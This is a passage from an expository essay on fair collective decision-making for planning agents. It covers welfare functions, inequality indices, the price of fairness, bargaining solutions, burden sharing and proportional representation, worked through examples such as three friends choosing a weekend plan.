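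The agent can avoid this by working out each person's expected utility first and then applying the function to those numbers, which respects Cal's choice. But it then treats a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same as a certain (5, 5), even though the toss is sure to leave one person with nothing. Given Harsanyi's theorem, we should expect some problem like this when the agent departs from the sum, and no version of the priority view seems to avoid both problems.

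### Rules with a threshold

Instead of blending the two aims smoothly, an agent can switch between them. The economists Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed two such rules for two people, and John Hooker and H. Paul Williams extended one of them to larger groups. As Chen and Hooker set it out, the planner picks a number Δ and maximises

W = (n − 1)Δ + max(u₁ − Δ, u_min) + … + max(uₙ − Δ, u_min),

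where u_min is the lowest utility. In other words, the planner counts everyone less than Δ above the worst-off person as if they were exactly Δ above, adds up the results and subtracts Δ. When Δ is 0 this is the sum, and when Δ is very large it is maximin. The attraction is that Δ has a meaning people can discuss. Anyone within Δ of the bottom counts as disadvantaged, and the planner treats them all as being in the worst-off person's position.

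With the friends' ratings, the rule selects the hike when Δ is below 2.5 and the city trip when it is above. It never selects the cabin. All three friends rate the city trip equally, so its score rises by two points for each one-point increase in Δ. The cabin's score stays at 19 until Δ reaches 3, and by then the city trip's score is 21.

The other rule starts from the sum and switches to maximin when inequality becomes too great. Chen and Hooker's extension of it to larger groups amounts to capping each person's utility at Δ above the worst-off person's and then adding up the results. A small Δ gives maximin and a large one gives the sum. The rule selects the city trip for a Δ below 1.5, the cabin from 1.5 to 8, and the hike above 8. This works much better for the friends, because a Δ of 4, which ignores any satisfaction more than four points above Cal's, selects the cabin, the obvious compromise.

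Chen and Hooker suggest the original Hooker–Williams rule when fairness is the main concern, as in health care, and the capping rule when efficiency is, as in telecommunications. Both rules can fail to account for people near the bottom. With Δ at 3, the Hooker–Williams rule gives (7, 7, 4) and (4, 4, 4) the same score, although the first is better for two people and worse for no one. The score can even fall when a richer person gives to a poorer one. Moving two points from the third person to the second turns (0, 1, 6) into (0, 3, 4) and lowers the score from 9 to 7.

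This matters most when nobody can do much for the worst-off person. A patient with a very poor prognosis sets the minimum under every plan, and other patients within Δ of that minimum stop counting separately. Chen and Hooker address this by combining the sum with leximin instead of maximin. The planner solves for the worst-off person's utility, fixes it, then solves again with priority for the next worst-off, and continues until everyone left is more than Δ above the minimum. They report markedly better solutions in a health-care problem with such patients and in an earthquake-shelter problem where some neighbourhoods are far from every possible site.

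### Measuring inequality alone

Inequality indices measure only how evenly people share utility. The most familiar is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It takes the absolute difference between every pair of people, averages over all n² ordered pairs (including each person paired with themselves), and divides by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n² × mean).

A value of 0 means perfect equality. Jain's index, which comes from work on shared computer systems, is the square of the sum divided by n times the sum of the squares:

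J = (Σ uᵢ)² / (n Σ uᵢ²).

Jain's fairness index for n people runs from 1/n, when one person has all the utility, to 1, when everyone has the same amount. Cheng and colleagues score group trips with an even simpler measure, the ratio of the lowest utility to the highest.

Suppose the agent adds plan F, a damp campsite worth 4 to each friend.

| Plan | Ratings | Sum | Gini | Jain | Lowest ÷ highest |
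|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 9, 1) | 20 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| B | (8, 7, 4) | 19 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| C | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three indices rank the campsite above the cabin, even though Cal is equally happy with either and Ana and Ben lose seven points between them by camping. This ranking is an example of levelling down, and no social welfare function in the alpha family can produce it at any finite a, because raising somebody's utility always raises the score. The indices also rank the campsite level with the city trip, although the city trip is better for everybody.

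An agent could avoid the worst of this by discarding dominated plans first, but Chen and Hooker point out that an index may still not distinguish extremes at the bottom from extremes at the top. For example, one person does much worse than the others in (2, 8, 8), and one does much better in (4, 4, 10), but both have a sum of 18, a Gini coefficient of 0.22 and a Jain index of 0.82. Most people who care about fairness would prefer one to the other.

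Sometimes equality isn't the goal. *Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements*, which studies how to divide settlement money among counties, uses alpha fairness instead of the Gini coefficient for this reason. Equal utilities would not have persuaded every county to sign.

An index works better as one part of a welfare function. Chen and Hooker describe a proposal by Ohad Eisenhandler and Michal Tzur to multiply the sum by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. This gives 14 for the hike, 16.3 for the cabin, 15 for the city trip and 12 for the campsite. With three people, the product equals a weighted sum, with weights of 5/3 for the worst-off person, 1 for the middle one and 1/3 for the best-off. Every weight is positive, so a dominated plan can never win. These particular weights are harder to justify, and Chen and Hooker make the same complaint about weighted mixtures generally.

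### The price of fairness

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) defines the price of fairness as the difference between the highest possible group utility and the fair plan's group utility, divided by the highest possible. For the friends, the highest possible sum is 20. On these ratings, Nash welfare picks the cabin, which has a price of fairness of (20 − 19)/20, or 5%, and maximin picks the city trip, which has a price of 25%.

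Bertsimas and colleagues then proved that for n people the price of fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness, their version of leximin. In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2025) later found that the first formula is exact only when n is a perfect square, and worked out the true maximum for other group sizes.

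| People | Proportional fairness (2011 bound) | Proportional fairness (exact) | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 51.0% |

These numbers are reassuring for couples and small groups, but they depend on two assumptions. Every person must have the same maximum utility, and the set of achievable utility vectors must be closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that if the group can achieve two vectors, it can also achieve any weighted average of them. Taking turns or drawing lots usually makes the set convex.

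The friends' weekend satisfies neither assumption, because they are choosing among three separate plans and their best ratings differ (10, 9 and 5). Max-min fairness in these theorems also differs from maximin on the raw ratings, because it first divides each person's utility by the most that person could get. The cabin gives Ana 80% of her best, Ben 78% and Cal 80%, so this version selects the cabin, which lowers total utility by 5% from its maximum. The city trip's loss equals the three-person bound only by coincidence, since the theorem doesn't apply here.

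A small change to the weekend example shows how the worst case arises. Suppose Ana cares only about Saturday and wants to climb, while Ben cares only about Sunday and wants to visit museums. Cal wants to take a course that needs the same share of both days. Each person's utility is the fraction of their wish that the plan fulfills. Leaving Cal out gives Ana and Ben 1 each, for a total of 2. Max-min fairness gives everyone one half, for a total of 1.5. This is a 25% loss, the largest possible under that rule with three people. Nash welfare gives Ana and Ben two thirds each and Cal one third, for a total of 1.67. The loss is 16.7%, which is also the largest possible under that rule with three people.

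Fairness greatly reduces the group's total utility here because every hour for Cal takes an hour each from Ana and Ben. Bertsimas and colleagues use the same structure in a communication network, where some users need a single link and others need every link at once. As the group grows, one demanding person can take resources from more people, and both bounds approach 100%.

Unequal maximum utilities can raise the price of fairness. Cao and colleagues show that it peaks when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. Suppose Ana could get up to 100 and Cal up to 1, and they can split a day in any proportion. Nash welfare gives each of them half the day, so their utilities are 50 and 0.5 and the group loses 49.5%. Maximin on the raw numbers loses 98%, because it holds Ana just below 1 to match Cal. For maximum utilities of 10, 9 and 5, the exact formula caps the price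 of proportional fairness at about 26%, compared with 46% from the 2011 formula. The cap assumes that the friends can mix their plans.

Without mixing plans, there is no useful limit on how much group utility fairness can sacrifice, even for two people. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which the planner can satisfy one person fully, satisfy the other fully, or give both almost nothing. On the friends' scale, the options might be worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0.1). Maximin and Nash welfare both select the last option, which loses 98% of the group utility. But if the two people can alternate over several weekends, each averages 5 and no group utility is lost. An agent should therefore check whether people can take turns before telling them that fairness would greatly reduce group utility.

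The measure also assumes that the group could have had the plan with the highest sum. Bertsimas and colleagues doubt this for air traffic, where delays cost US airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published many methods for minimising the total cost, but nearly all went unused, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than under existing practice. If Cal would rather stay at home than go on the hike, the 20 points were never available, so calling the cabin 5% worse is misleading.

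### Efficiency, comfort and fairness among a thousand agents

In some systems the group's plan consists of choices that each household makes for itself. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) studies how software agents can make such choices jointly without a central planner. Its simulations used 1,000 agents, each choosing one plan from its own short list. The list contained 10 schedules for a household's electricity use over a day in one dataset, up to 23 bicycle-sharing trips in another, and 16 plans in a synthetic dataset.

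Every plan had a discomfort cost for the person concerned. The agents minimised a weighted sum of three quantities:

- inefficiency, which measures how unevenly the combined plans load the system, for example through peaks in electricity demand
- the average discomfort
- unfairness, which is the standard deviation of discomfort across people.

The agents formed a tree. In each round they passed proposals and running totals up to the root, which sent back decisions on what to accept. The standard deviation needs only the sum of the costs and the sum of their squares, so adding fairness required hardly any extra communication. Nikolíc and colleagues varied the three weights in steps of 0.01 and ran all 5,151 combinations on each dataset.

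When the agents minimised only inefficiency, discomfort was spread unevenly. When they minimised only discomfort, everyone was about equally comfortable but nobody coordinated. Minimising only unfairness spread discomfort much more evenly and, according to Nikolíc and colleagues, kept significant efficiency.

The aims conflicted more in some datasets than in others. In the synthetic set, the undominated results varied widely in both inefficiency and unfairness, so improving one generally meant worsening the other. In the electricity data, they varied mainly in unfairness. In the bicycle data, only 17 of the 5,151 settings were undominated, and most results lay close together. The paper plots these trade-offs but doesn't report how much efficiency is lost for a given gain in fairness, so there is no figure to compare with the 5% and 25% in the weekend example.

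The bicycle results are also hard to interpret. According to the results section, discomfort was evenly spread from the start, with little room for improvement, but the conclusion cites the same dataset as a prominent case of efficiency overburdening a few people.

The weights alone are a poor guide to priorities. Inefficiency had much larger values than the other two quantities, so it dominated most settings, and the useful range of weights was 0.9 to 1. Giving two aims a weight of 0.5 each does not make them equally important unless they are measured in the same unit.

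The unfairness measure also brings back levelling down. A small increase in one person's discomfort raises the average, but if that person was better off than average, it also lowers the standard deviation. Let w_d be the weight on discomfort and w_f the weight on unfairness. The formula implies that, if inefficiency stays the same, making someone slightly less comfortable improves the score whenever their discomfort is more than w_d/w_f standard deviations below the average. In one set of runs, Nikolíc and colleagues put half the weight on inefficiency, half on unfairness and none on discomfort. With those weights, the agents could improve their score by making anyone who was more comfortable than average less comfortable, even if nobody else gained.

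## What plan would the people agree on if they bargained?

So far we have assumed that the agent can choose any plan for the friends, but Cal can refuse to go on the hike. Bargaining theory is a way to work out which plan would be a reasonable settlement when anyone can refuse to take part.

A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility vectors the group can reach and a disagreement point, or fallback, which is what each principal gets if the group doesn't agree on a joint plan. Nobody will accept a plan that leaves them below their fallback. Theorists usually also let the group draw lots between plans, which makes the set of reachable vectors convex. Each lottery is then valued at its expected utility, so the ratings must be vNM utilities.

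### Nash's solution

In 1950 John Nash set aside the details of offers and counter-offers and asked what conditions a settlement should meet. He proposed four:

- Efficiency: no other feasible plan is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from everybody's position, everybody gains equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility scale doesn't change the chosen plan.
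- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some plans become unavailable, but the chosen plan and the fallback remain, the group still chooses the same plan.

The last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's, but Arrow's restricts whose preferences over which plans may count, while Nash's concerns what happens when the set of plans shrinks.

Nash proved that exactly one solution meets all four conditions, a result that *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) takes as its starting point. With u for utilities and d for the disagreement point, the group should maximise

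(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

To see why, note that scale invariance lets us choose each person's zero and unit so that the fallback is worth 0 to everybody and the plan with the highest product is worth 1 to everybody. No feasible plan can then have utilities that add up to more than n, the number of people. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance t and otherwise kept the highest-product plan would raise the product from 1 to roughly 1 + t × (its sum − n), which is impossible because 1 is the maximum. The feasible plans therefore lie within the larger set of all vectors of gains that sum to at most n. This set is symmetric, so by efficiency and symmetry the group must choose (1, 1, …, 1) from it. By independence, it must choose the same plan from the original set.

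Rescaling Cal's utilities no longer changes which plan is chosen. Changing their unit never affected which plan had the highest product. Adding 10 to them did, but now that also raises Cal's fallback by 10, so Cal's gains stay the same.

If all three friends would otherwise spend a weekend worth nothing, the fallback is (0, 0, 0) and the products are again 90 for the hike, 224 for the cabin and 125 for the city trip. The cabin has the highest product, and drawing lots can't improve on it. Cookson and colleagues give a test for this, which divides each person's gain under another plan by their gain under the chosen one, then averages the results. If no other plan averages above 1, the chosen plan has the highest product, even among lotteries. Measured against the cabin, the hike averages 0.93 and the city trip 0.86. Nash's solution therefore weighs percentage changes. Moving from the cabin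 to the hike would raise Ana's gain by 25% and Ben's by 29%, but cut Cal's by 75%.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Suppose only Ana and Cal are planning, both have a fallback of 0, and they can draw lots among plans worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5). Nash's solution is (7.5, 7.5). Then they discover a plan worth (10, 7). For any given utility for Ana, they can now give Cal at least as much as before, and usually more. But the new plan also changes Nash's solution to (10, 7), which gives Cal half a point less.

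In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing independence with a monotonicity axiom that rules this out. *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (2014) gives the two-person version. If one person's highest possible utility stays the same, and at every level of that person's utility a second person can get at least as much as before, the second person must not end up worse off.

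With Nash's remaining three conditions, this again leaves one solution. It is the efficient point at which both people get the same share of their own maximum, which is the most they could gain under any plan that everyone would accept. Ana and Cal would draw lots, taking the new plan about 77% of the time and Cal's favourite otherwise, for an expected 7.7 each. Both benefit from the discovery. The solution uses only shares, so it doesn't depend on the unit used to measure each person's utility.

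With three or more people, the solution can be inefficient. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example with a fallback of (0, 0, 0) and plans worth (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The highest possible equal shares are (½, ½, ½), but a coin toss between the last two plans gives (1, ½, ½), which is better for the first person and no worse for the others. No solution for three or more people can combine efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. The usual fix is to apply leximin to the shares, which gives (1, ½, ½) here.

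The friends can use a similar rule without lotteries by choosing the plan whose lowest share is highest. When the fallback is (0, 0, 0), this rule is the same as the max-min fairness of Bertsimas and colleagues, and it selects the cabin.

### Should unavailable plans matter?

The dispute over Nash's independence condition is about which facts are relevant. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* gives two versions of one problem. The second player could get as much as 100 in one version and at most 50 in the other, but Nash's solution is (5, 50) in both. The second player can reasonably complain that the extra possibilities in the first version should have been worth something. If the larger set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 100), Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is also (5, 50) there, but it becomes about (6.7, 33.3) when the second player's maximum is cut to 50.

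There is also a good argument for Nash's solution. Suppose Cal mentions a chess tournament that would be worth 10 to Cal and nothing to the others. Nobody expects the three of them to go, but Cal's maximum rises from 5 to 10. The cabin now gives Cal only 40% of that maximum, so the city trip becomes the plan whose lowest share is highest, at 50%. Nash's solution stays with the cabin. This sensitivity to added options is a concern for an agent that lets people add to the list, much like Cal's offer to move house under the 0-to-1 scaling.

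Each solution therefore protects people from a different kind of unfair surprise. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage, and cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred something closer to Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. This gives some reason to expect a group to find Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution fairer, but it doesn't settle which solution is fairer.

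### Equal gains

Kalai also developed the egalitarian solution, which raises everyone's gain by the same amount until no further equal increase is possible. With a fallback of (0, 0, 0), it selects the city trip, where everyone gains five points. The solution is strongly monotonic, meaning that adding options never makes anyone worse off.

The drawback of the egalitarian solution is that the agent must know that a point for Ana equals a point for Cal. The solution is maximin applied to gains, so changing Cal's unit can change the plan it selects, as it did for maximin. The equal-loss solution, which *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) attributes to Chun, has the same requirement and places everyone equally far below their own ideal. Of the three weekends, the cabin comes closest to this, with losses of 2, 2 and 1.

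### When Ana and Ben can do without Cal

Now suppose Ana and Ben could go climbing by themselves, which would be worth 7 to Ana and 6 to Ben. Cal would stay at home. The fallback becomes (7, 6, 0), and the city trip is no longer an option because Ana and Ben would both refuse it.

| Fallback | Plan | Gains | Product | Lowest share of best gain | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | A | (10, 9, 1) | 90 | 20% | 1 |
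| (0, 0, 0) | B | (8, 7, 4) | 224 | 78% | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | C | (5, 5, 5) | 125 | 50% | 5 |
| (7, 6, 0) | A | (3, 3, 1) | 9 | 25% | 1 |
| (7, 6, 0) | B | (1, 1, 4) | 4 | 33% | 1 |

Nash's solution switches to the hike, by a product of 9 to 4. Cal's utility falls from 4 to 1, although the three weekends and everybody's opinion of them have not changed. If lotteries are allowed, the highest product comes from choosing the hike with a probability of about 72% and the cabin otherwise, which gives Cal an expected utility of 1.8. The share-based rule still selects the cabin. The egalitarian rule produces a tie, which leximin breaks in favour of the hike.

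A good alternative would help Cal in the same way. If Ana and Ben had nothing else to do and Cal had an invitation worth 3.5, the hike would no longer be an option and the city trip would beat the cabin by 37.5 to 28.

The obvious reason for a planner who wants to be fair to respect such advantages is that people will leave if the plan is worse than what they could get elsewhere. This justifies discarding the city trip, but not choosing the hike over the cabin. The cabin gives Ana 8 and Ben 7, so both would still rather come than go climbing without Cal.

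A defender of Nash's solution needs a stronger claim, that people are entitled to their fallbacks and should divide only the gains from cooperating. This is plausible if Ana spent months organising the climbing trip. It is much less plausible if Ana and Ben have agreed to leave Cal out unless they get their way, because they created Cal's bad fallback themselves.

Philosophers debated a version of this in the 1950s. Richard Braithwaite applied bargaining theory to a pianist and a trumpeter who live within earshot, and gave the trumpeter more evenings to play because he minded less if both played at once. John Rawls replied that sharing according to who can threaten more is hardly fair. That seems right for a planner who is supposed to be impartial, though Nash's solution may still be a good prediction of what hard bargainers would accept.

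### Choosing a fallback in practice

An agent that asks people about their outside options gives them a reason to exaggerate. If everyone's outside option is really worth 0 but Ana claims hers is worth 7.1, the hike beats the cabin 26.1 to 25.2. The agent can check some claims, such as whether Ana has a ticket to something else, but not how much she would enjoy it.

For a recurring decision, the existing arrangement is easier to observe. A committee could use last year's budget, and a household could use its current rota. But anyone who did badly last year then starts from a weak position this year.

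The agent could also construct a fallback, for example by supposing that the friends would draw lots for who decides. Ana and Ben would each pick the hike and Cal the city trip, so the expected utilities are (8.3, 7.7, 2.3). Everyone has an equal chance of deciding, but the hike has a two-in-three chance of being chosen because both Ana and Ben want it. No single plan is acceptable to all three, since the cabin gives Ana and Ben less than the fallback does, and the hike gives Cal less. A coin toss between the cabin and the hike has expected utilities of (9, 8, 2.5), which is acceptable to everyone.

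A more attractive method separates the fallback's two jobs. The agent can use people's real outside options to rule out plans that somebody would refuse, and measure gains from a common outcome, such as everybody staying at home. With outside options of (7, 6, 0), this rules out the city trip and then selects the cabin by 224 to 90. Ana and Ben can still leave, but their outside options don't get them a bigger share. Because gains are measured from an outcome rather than a fixed number, rescaling anyone's utilities still doesn't change the choice.

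### Why a coin toss can beat both of its results

Harsanyi assumed a planner whose own preferences obey the expected-utility axioms. Peitler and Schlag prove that no such planner could arrive at either Nash's solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's in every problem.

Their proof needs only two people and a prize that one of them can have. The outcomes are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), lotteries between them are possible, and the fallback is (0, 0). Both solutions select only (½, ½), which a fair coin toss achieves. So the planner must strictly prefer the toss to giving the prize to either person. But under the expected-utility axioms, a lottery between two outcomes can never be better than both.

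This is the conflict behind Diamond's objection to comparing expected totals. Many people would say that the coin toss is fairer and that the axioms are therefore wrong for groups. But a planner who ranks a toss above giving Ana the prize has the same reason to toss again after the coin lands in her favour. An agent that uses either solution therefore has to commit to the result beforehand. It also has to combine people's expected utilities from the whole lottery, instead of averaging scores for the separate plans.

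Peitler and Schlag prefer to keep the axioms. They again scale each person's utility from 0 to 1, with 0 now at the person's fallback and 1 at their best acceptable plan, and maximise the sum. With fallbacks of (0, 0, 0), the cabin scores 2.38, the hike 2.2 and the city trip 2.06. With (7, 6, 0), the hike wins by 2.25 to 1.67, so this rule also leaves Cal worse off when the others have better fallbacks.

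Peitler and Schlag's solution also protects equality less. In one of their examples, one person's utility equals the share of a surplus that they keep, while the other's equals their share raised to the power 0.4. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives them utilities of (0.65, 0.65), Nash's (0.71, 0.61) and Peitler and Schlag's (0.78, 0.54). *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives a relative utilitarian solution for bargaining from a different set of axioms, including a weaker independence condition that both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solutions satisfy. The disagreement is thus mainly about whether a group's preferences should obey expected-utility theory.

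### When every option hurts somebody

A town that must put a landfill somewhere has no disagreement point, and every site leaves somebody worse off than before. Multiplying negative gains gives nonsensical rankings. For two people, (−5, −5) has a product of 25 and ranks above (−1, −1), which has a product of 1. For three people, (−1, −1, −1) has a product of −1, which ranks above (−5, −5, −5) at −125 but below (0, −10, −10) at 0.

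Writing the harms as positive costs doesn't help by itself. Cookson and colleagues point out that maximising the product of costs gives burdens to the people who dislike them most. Minimising the product means looking for a plan in which one person bears no cost, because a single zero makes the product zero whatever happens to the others.

Economists have found a solution for chores that people can divide. They discard every dominated division, then choose the remaining one with the largest product of costs. If Ana and Ben equally dislike the washing-up, each does half. Cookson and colleagues show that a version of this also works for shared burdens, provided that, for each person, some option imposes a cost on that person alone. Nobody then has an expected cost above 1/n of their own worst case.

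Many shared burdens don't meet this condition. Suppose Ana and Ben live beside one possible landfill site and Cal lives beside the other, and living next to the landfill lowers a person's utility by 1. If a lottery picks the first site with probability p, their expected losses are p, p and 1 − p. No lottery dominates another, and the product p²(1 − p) is highest at p = ⅔, so the larger group is more likely to get the landfill. With ten people beside the first site and one beside the second, the probability that the ten get it would be 10/11. This example follows one in the paper, and its result is the opposite of proportional influence.

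Cookson and colleagues offer two replacements for the usual test of whether a subgroup could do better with its own share of influence. Under the bounded-externality core, a subgroup can object to a lottery by proposing another, but the cost reduction it must achieve depends on how much cost it imposes on outsiders. This test works well for chores, but it can select outcomes that violate even a weak guarantee for individuals. The completion core is more cautious. A subgroup with a fraction s of the people decides the outcome with probability s, and each member assumes they get their own worst outcome otherwise. A lottery fails this test if a subgroup can still improve on it.

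Ana and Ben make up two thirds of their group. By choosing Cal's site with probability ⅔, each could keep their expected cost to at most ⅓, even if the worst outcome happened the rest of the time. The lottery that gives them an expected cost of ⅔ therefore fails, and only the one with p = ⅓ passes.

The paper's own rule for the general case, Flipped-MNW, turns burdens into benefits and applies Nash welfare to them. If each person's benefit is how much they save compared with their worst option, the savings in the landfill case are 1 − p, 1 − p and p. Their product is highest at p = ⅓, the sensible answer. The rule satisfies the completion core in general, but lacks some of the stronger guarantees available for chores. It also needs a list of sites that everyone accepts as realistic, because adding a terrible site can change the worst option that people compare against.

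### Two travellers who can help each other

Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, tested how much the choice of bargaining solution matters. In their test, two software agents cross a map, each trying to reach its own destination as fast as possible. At some places a task, such as opening a gate, delays an agent, and the delay is shorter if both agents do the task together. An agent may wait or take a detour to get help, but it may leave as soon as helping no longer benefits it.

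Shedlezki and Agmon looked for pairs of routes that are stable, meaning that neither agent could arrive sooner by changing only its own route. They proved that at least one such pair always exists. When a stable pair involves cooperation, the agents meet once, travel together and then part for good. Shedlezki and Agmon used this structure to write an algorithm that finds every undominated stable pair in polynomial time.

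Some maps have several such pairs, one better for the first agent and another for the second, so the agents can bargain over which to use. If they don't agree, each takes its own fastest route without help, and an agent's utility is the time it saves compared with that. They may draw lots between stable pairs. Since both agents count time in the same units, it makes sense to equalise their gains or add them up, which it doesn't for Ana's and Cal's enjoyment.

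The experiments used grid maps from a standard benchmark, with 100 random scenarios for each setting of how common and how valuable cooperation was. Thousands more scenarios varied route length and the distance between routes. The figures below come from the setting where agents could help each other at 70% of places and working alone took about ten times as long. They cover only scenarios with more than one stable pair.

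| How the agents choose | Total travel time above the lowest possible |
|---|---|
| Highest total saving | 1.6% |
| Nash | 1.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.5% |
| Egalitarian | 4.0% |
| Worst stable pair | 11.2% |
| No cooperation | 173% |

Under all four solutions, the average agent needed about 40% of the time it would have taken alone, so reaching some agreement mattered far more than which solution the agents used. The solutions differed more on the shortest routes, where the egalitarian solution took 10.4% longer than the optimum and the solution with the highest total saving took 3.1% longer.

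These small differences may not carry over to a group holiday. The two agents wanted much the same thing, and at this setting they had on average only 1.65 stable pairs to choose from, so many scenarios left nothing to negotiate. Shedlezki and Agmon also report average and total times, which show how much time the agents lose overall under the egalitarian solution. They don't report how unequally the two agents shared the savings, so their results don't show how much more equal that solution is.

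## How is benefit shared across a plan with many parts?

In a plan with many parts, someone who loses on one part can win on another. Suppose ten friends plan ten evenings together. Six love opera and four love football. Each gains 1 from an evening they like and nothing from any other.

| Rule | Operas | Matches | Each opera lover | Each football fan | Group utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
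| Nash welfare | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 52 |
| Maximin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities means choosing opera every time, because an opera adds 6 to group utility and a match adds only 4. The price of fairness, which is the share of this maximum group utility lost by using a fairer rule, is 13% under Nash welfare and 17% under maximin.

Nash welfare produces proportional shares because it depends on percentage changes in utility. With k operas and j matches, replacing one match with an opera raises the utility of six people by a fraction of about 1/k and lowers the utility of the other four by about 1/j. These effects balance when 6/k = 4/j, which over ten evenings means six operas and four matches. This is the same split as if each friend had chosen one evening.

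A football fan could still object to getting four good evenings when an opera lover gets six, just because fewer people share the fan's taste. Maximin removes that gap, but it gives a group fewer evenings if its members enjoy each one more. If each opera gave opera lovers a benefit of 3 instead of 1, maximin would select three operas and seven matches, while Nash welfare would still select six operas and four matches.

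### Fair shares across separate decisions

Conitzer and colleagues study plans made up of separate decisions, which they call issues. The planner picks one alternative for each issue, and a person's utility for the plan is the sum of their utilities across the issues. Their proportional share standard applies to the plan as a whole, so each of the n people should get at least 1/n of the utility they would get by deciding every issue alone.

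Having many issues makes this share easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice and Bob disagree about each of three evenings, and each evening is worth 1 to whoever gets their way, both have a share of 1.5. One of them will get at most 1. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose three weaker guarantees:

- Proportionality up to one issue: each person would reach their proportional share if the planner changed one decision in their favour.
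- Round robin share: each person gets at least what they could be sure of if people took turns settling one issue each and this person always went last.
- Pessimistic proportional share: with m issues and n people, each person gets at least what they would get from settling m/n issues (rounded down), if those were the issues they cared about least.

Suppose Alice cares equally about eight evenings and Bob cares equally about only four of them. Bob's proportional share is 2, and so is his round robin share, because even when going second he can decide two of the evenings he cares about. His pessimistic share is 0, because the four evenings he gets to decide could be the ones that don't matter to him. A plan that gives Alice all eight evenings therefore meets the pessimistic share guarantee but not the other two.

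| Rule | Never dominated | Up to one issue | Round robin share | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leximin, rescaled | yes | at least half | yes | yes |
| Nash welfare | yes | yes | at least 1/n of it | at least 1/n of it |

Taking turns meets all three guarantees but can miss compromises that everyone would prefer. Suppose two people must decide two issues. On the first issue, the first person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and 0 to the second person. On the second issue, the second person's favourite is worth 1 to them and 0 to the first person. Each issue also has a compromise worth 2/3 to both. If they take turns, each person gets 1, but if they choose both compromises, each gets 4/3. The leximin rule in the table avoids this problem. It first rescales utilities so that everybody's round robin share equals 1.

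The weak guarantees for Nash welfare may seem surprising after the opera example. They arise when one person's wishes conflict with different people's wishes on different issues. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal plan three evenings, with utilities listed in that order:

| Evening | Ana's favourite | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | (10, 0, 0) | (2, 6, 6) |
| Saturday | (10, 0, 0) | (2, 10, 0) |
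| Sunday | (10, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 10) |

Nash welfare selects the alternative every evening, which gives totals of (6, 16, 16) and a product of 1,536. If Ana chose on Friday, the totals would be (14, 10, 10) and the product 1,400. Under Nash welfare, Ana therefore gets 6, less than her round robin share of 10. Most people would probably let her have Friday, as maximin does. The shortfall can be much worse in larger groups, and Conitzer and colleagues show that the 1/n guarantee can't be improved by more than a factor of about log n.

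Much of the computational difficulty comes from requiring a plan that no other plan dominates. A computer can quickly work out a plan by having people take turns. But finding an undominated plan that gives everybody even their pessimistic share is NP-hard, although Conitzer and colleagues have a fast method for the special case of dividing goods. They left open whether some undominated plan always meets both of the other guarantees.

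If the planner can randomise, or divide each issue into many small copies, maximising Nash welfare gives everyone their full proportional share, so weaker guarantees are unnecessary. For example, Alice and Bob can take one evening each and toss a coin for the third, which gives each an expected utility of 1.5.

All of this assumes that the parts of the plan don't affect one another, but on real trips they often do. A second museum is worth less after a long morning in the first, and a late opera spoils an early hike the next morning.

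### What like-minded people are owed

Guaranteeing each friend a proportional share does very little for the football fans. Each friend's share of the ten evenings is one evening, so a plan with nine operas and one match meets this guarantee, even though the football fans are four tenths of the group and would get only a tenth of the evenings.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives guarantees to groups. In each round, people state which options they approve, and a person's utility is the number of decisions they approve. If 40% of the people can agree on an option in every round, they are guaranteed 40% of the decisions. If they can agree in only half the rounds, they are guaranteed 20%. The guarantee covers every possible subset of people, so nobody has to identify minorities in advance.

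The weaker form of the guarantee, proportional justified representation, counts a decision towards a group's share if any member approves it. The planner can therefore satisfy different members at different times, leaving each with little. Chandak and colleagues give the example of two people, out of four, who agree in all eight rounds and are owed four decisions. The planner can meet the weaker guarantee with two decisions that only the first approves and two that only the second approves. The stronger form, extended justified representation, rules this out by requiring at least one member to approve all four.

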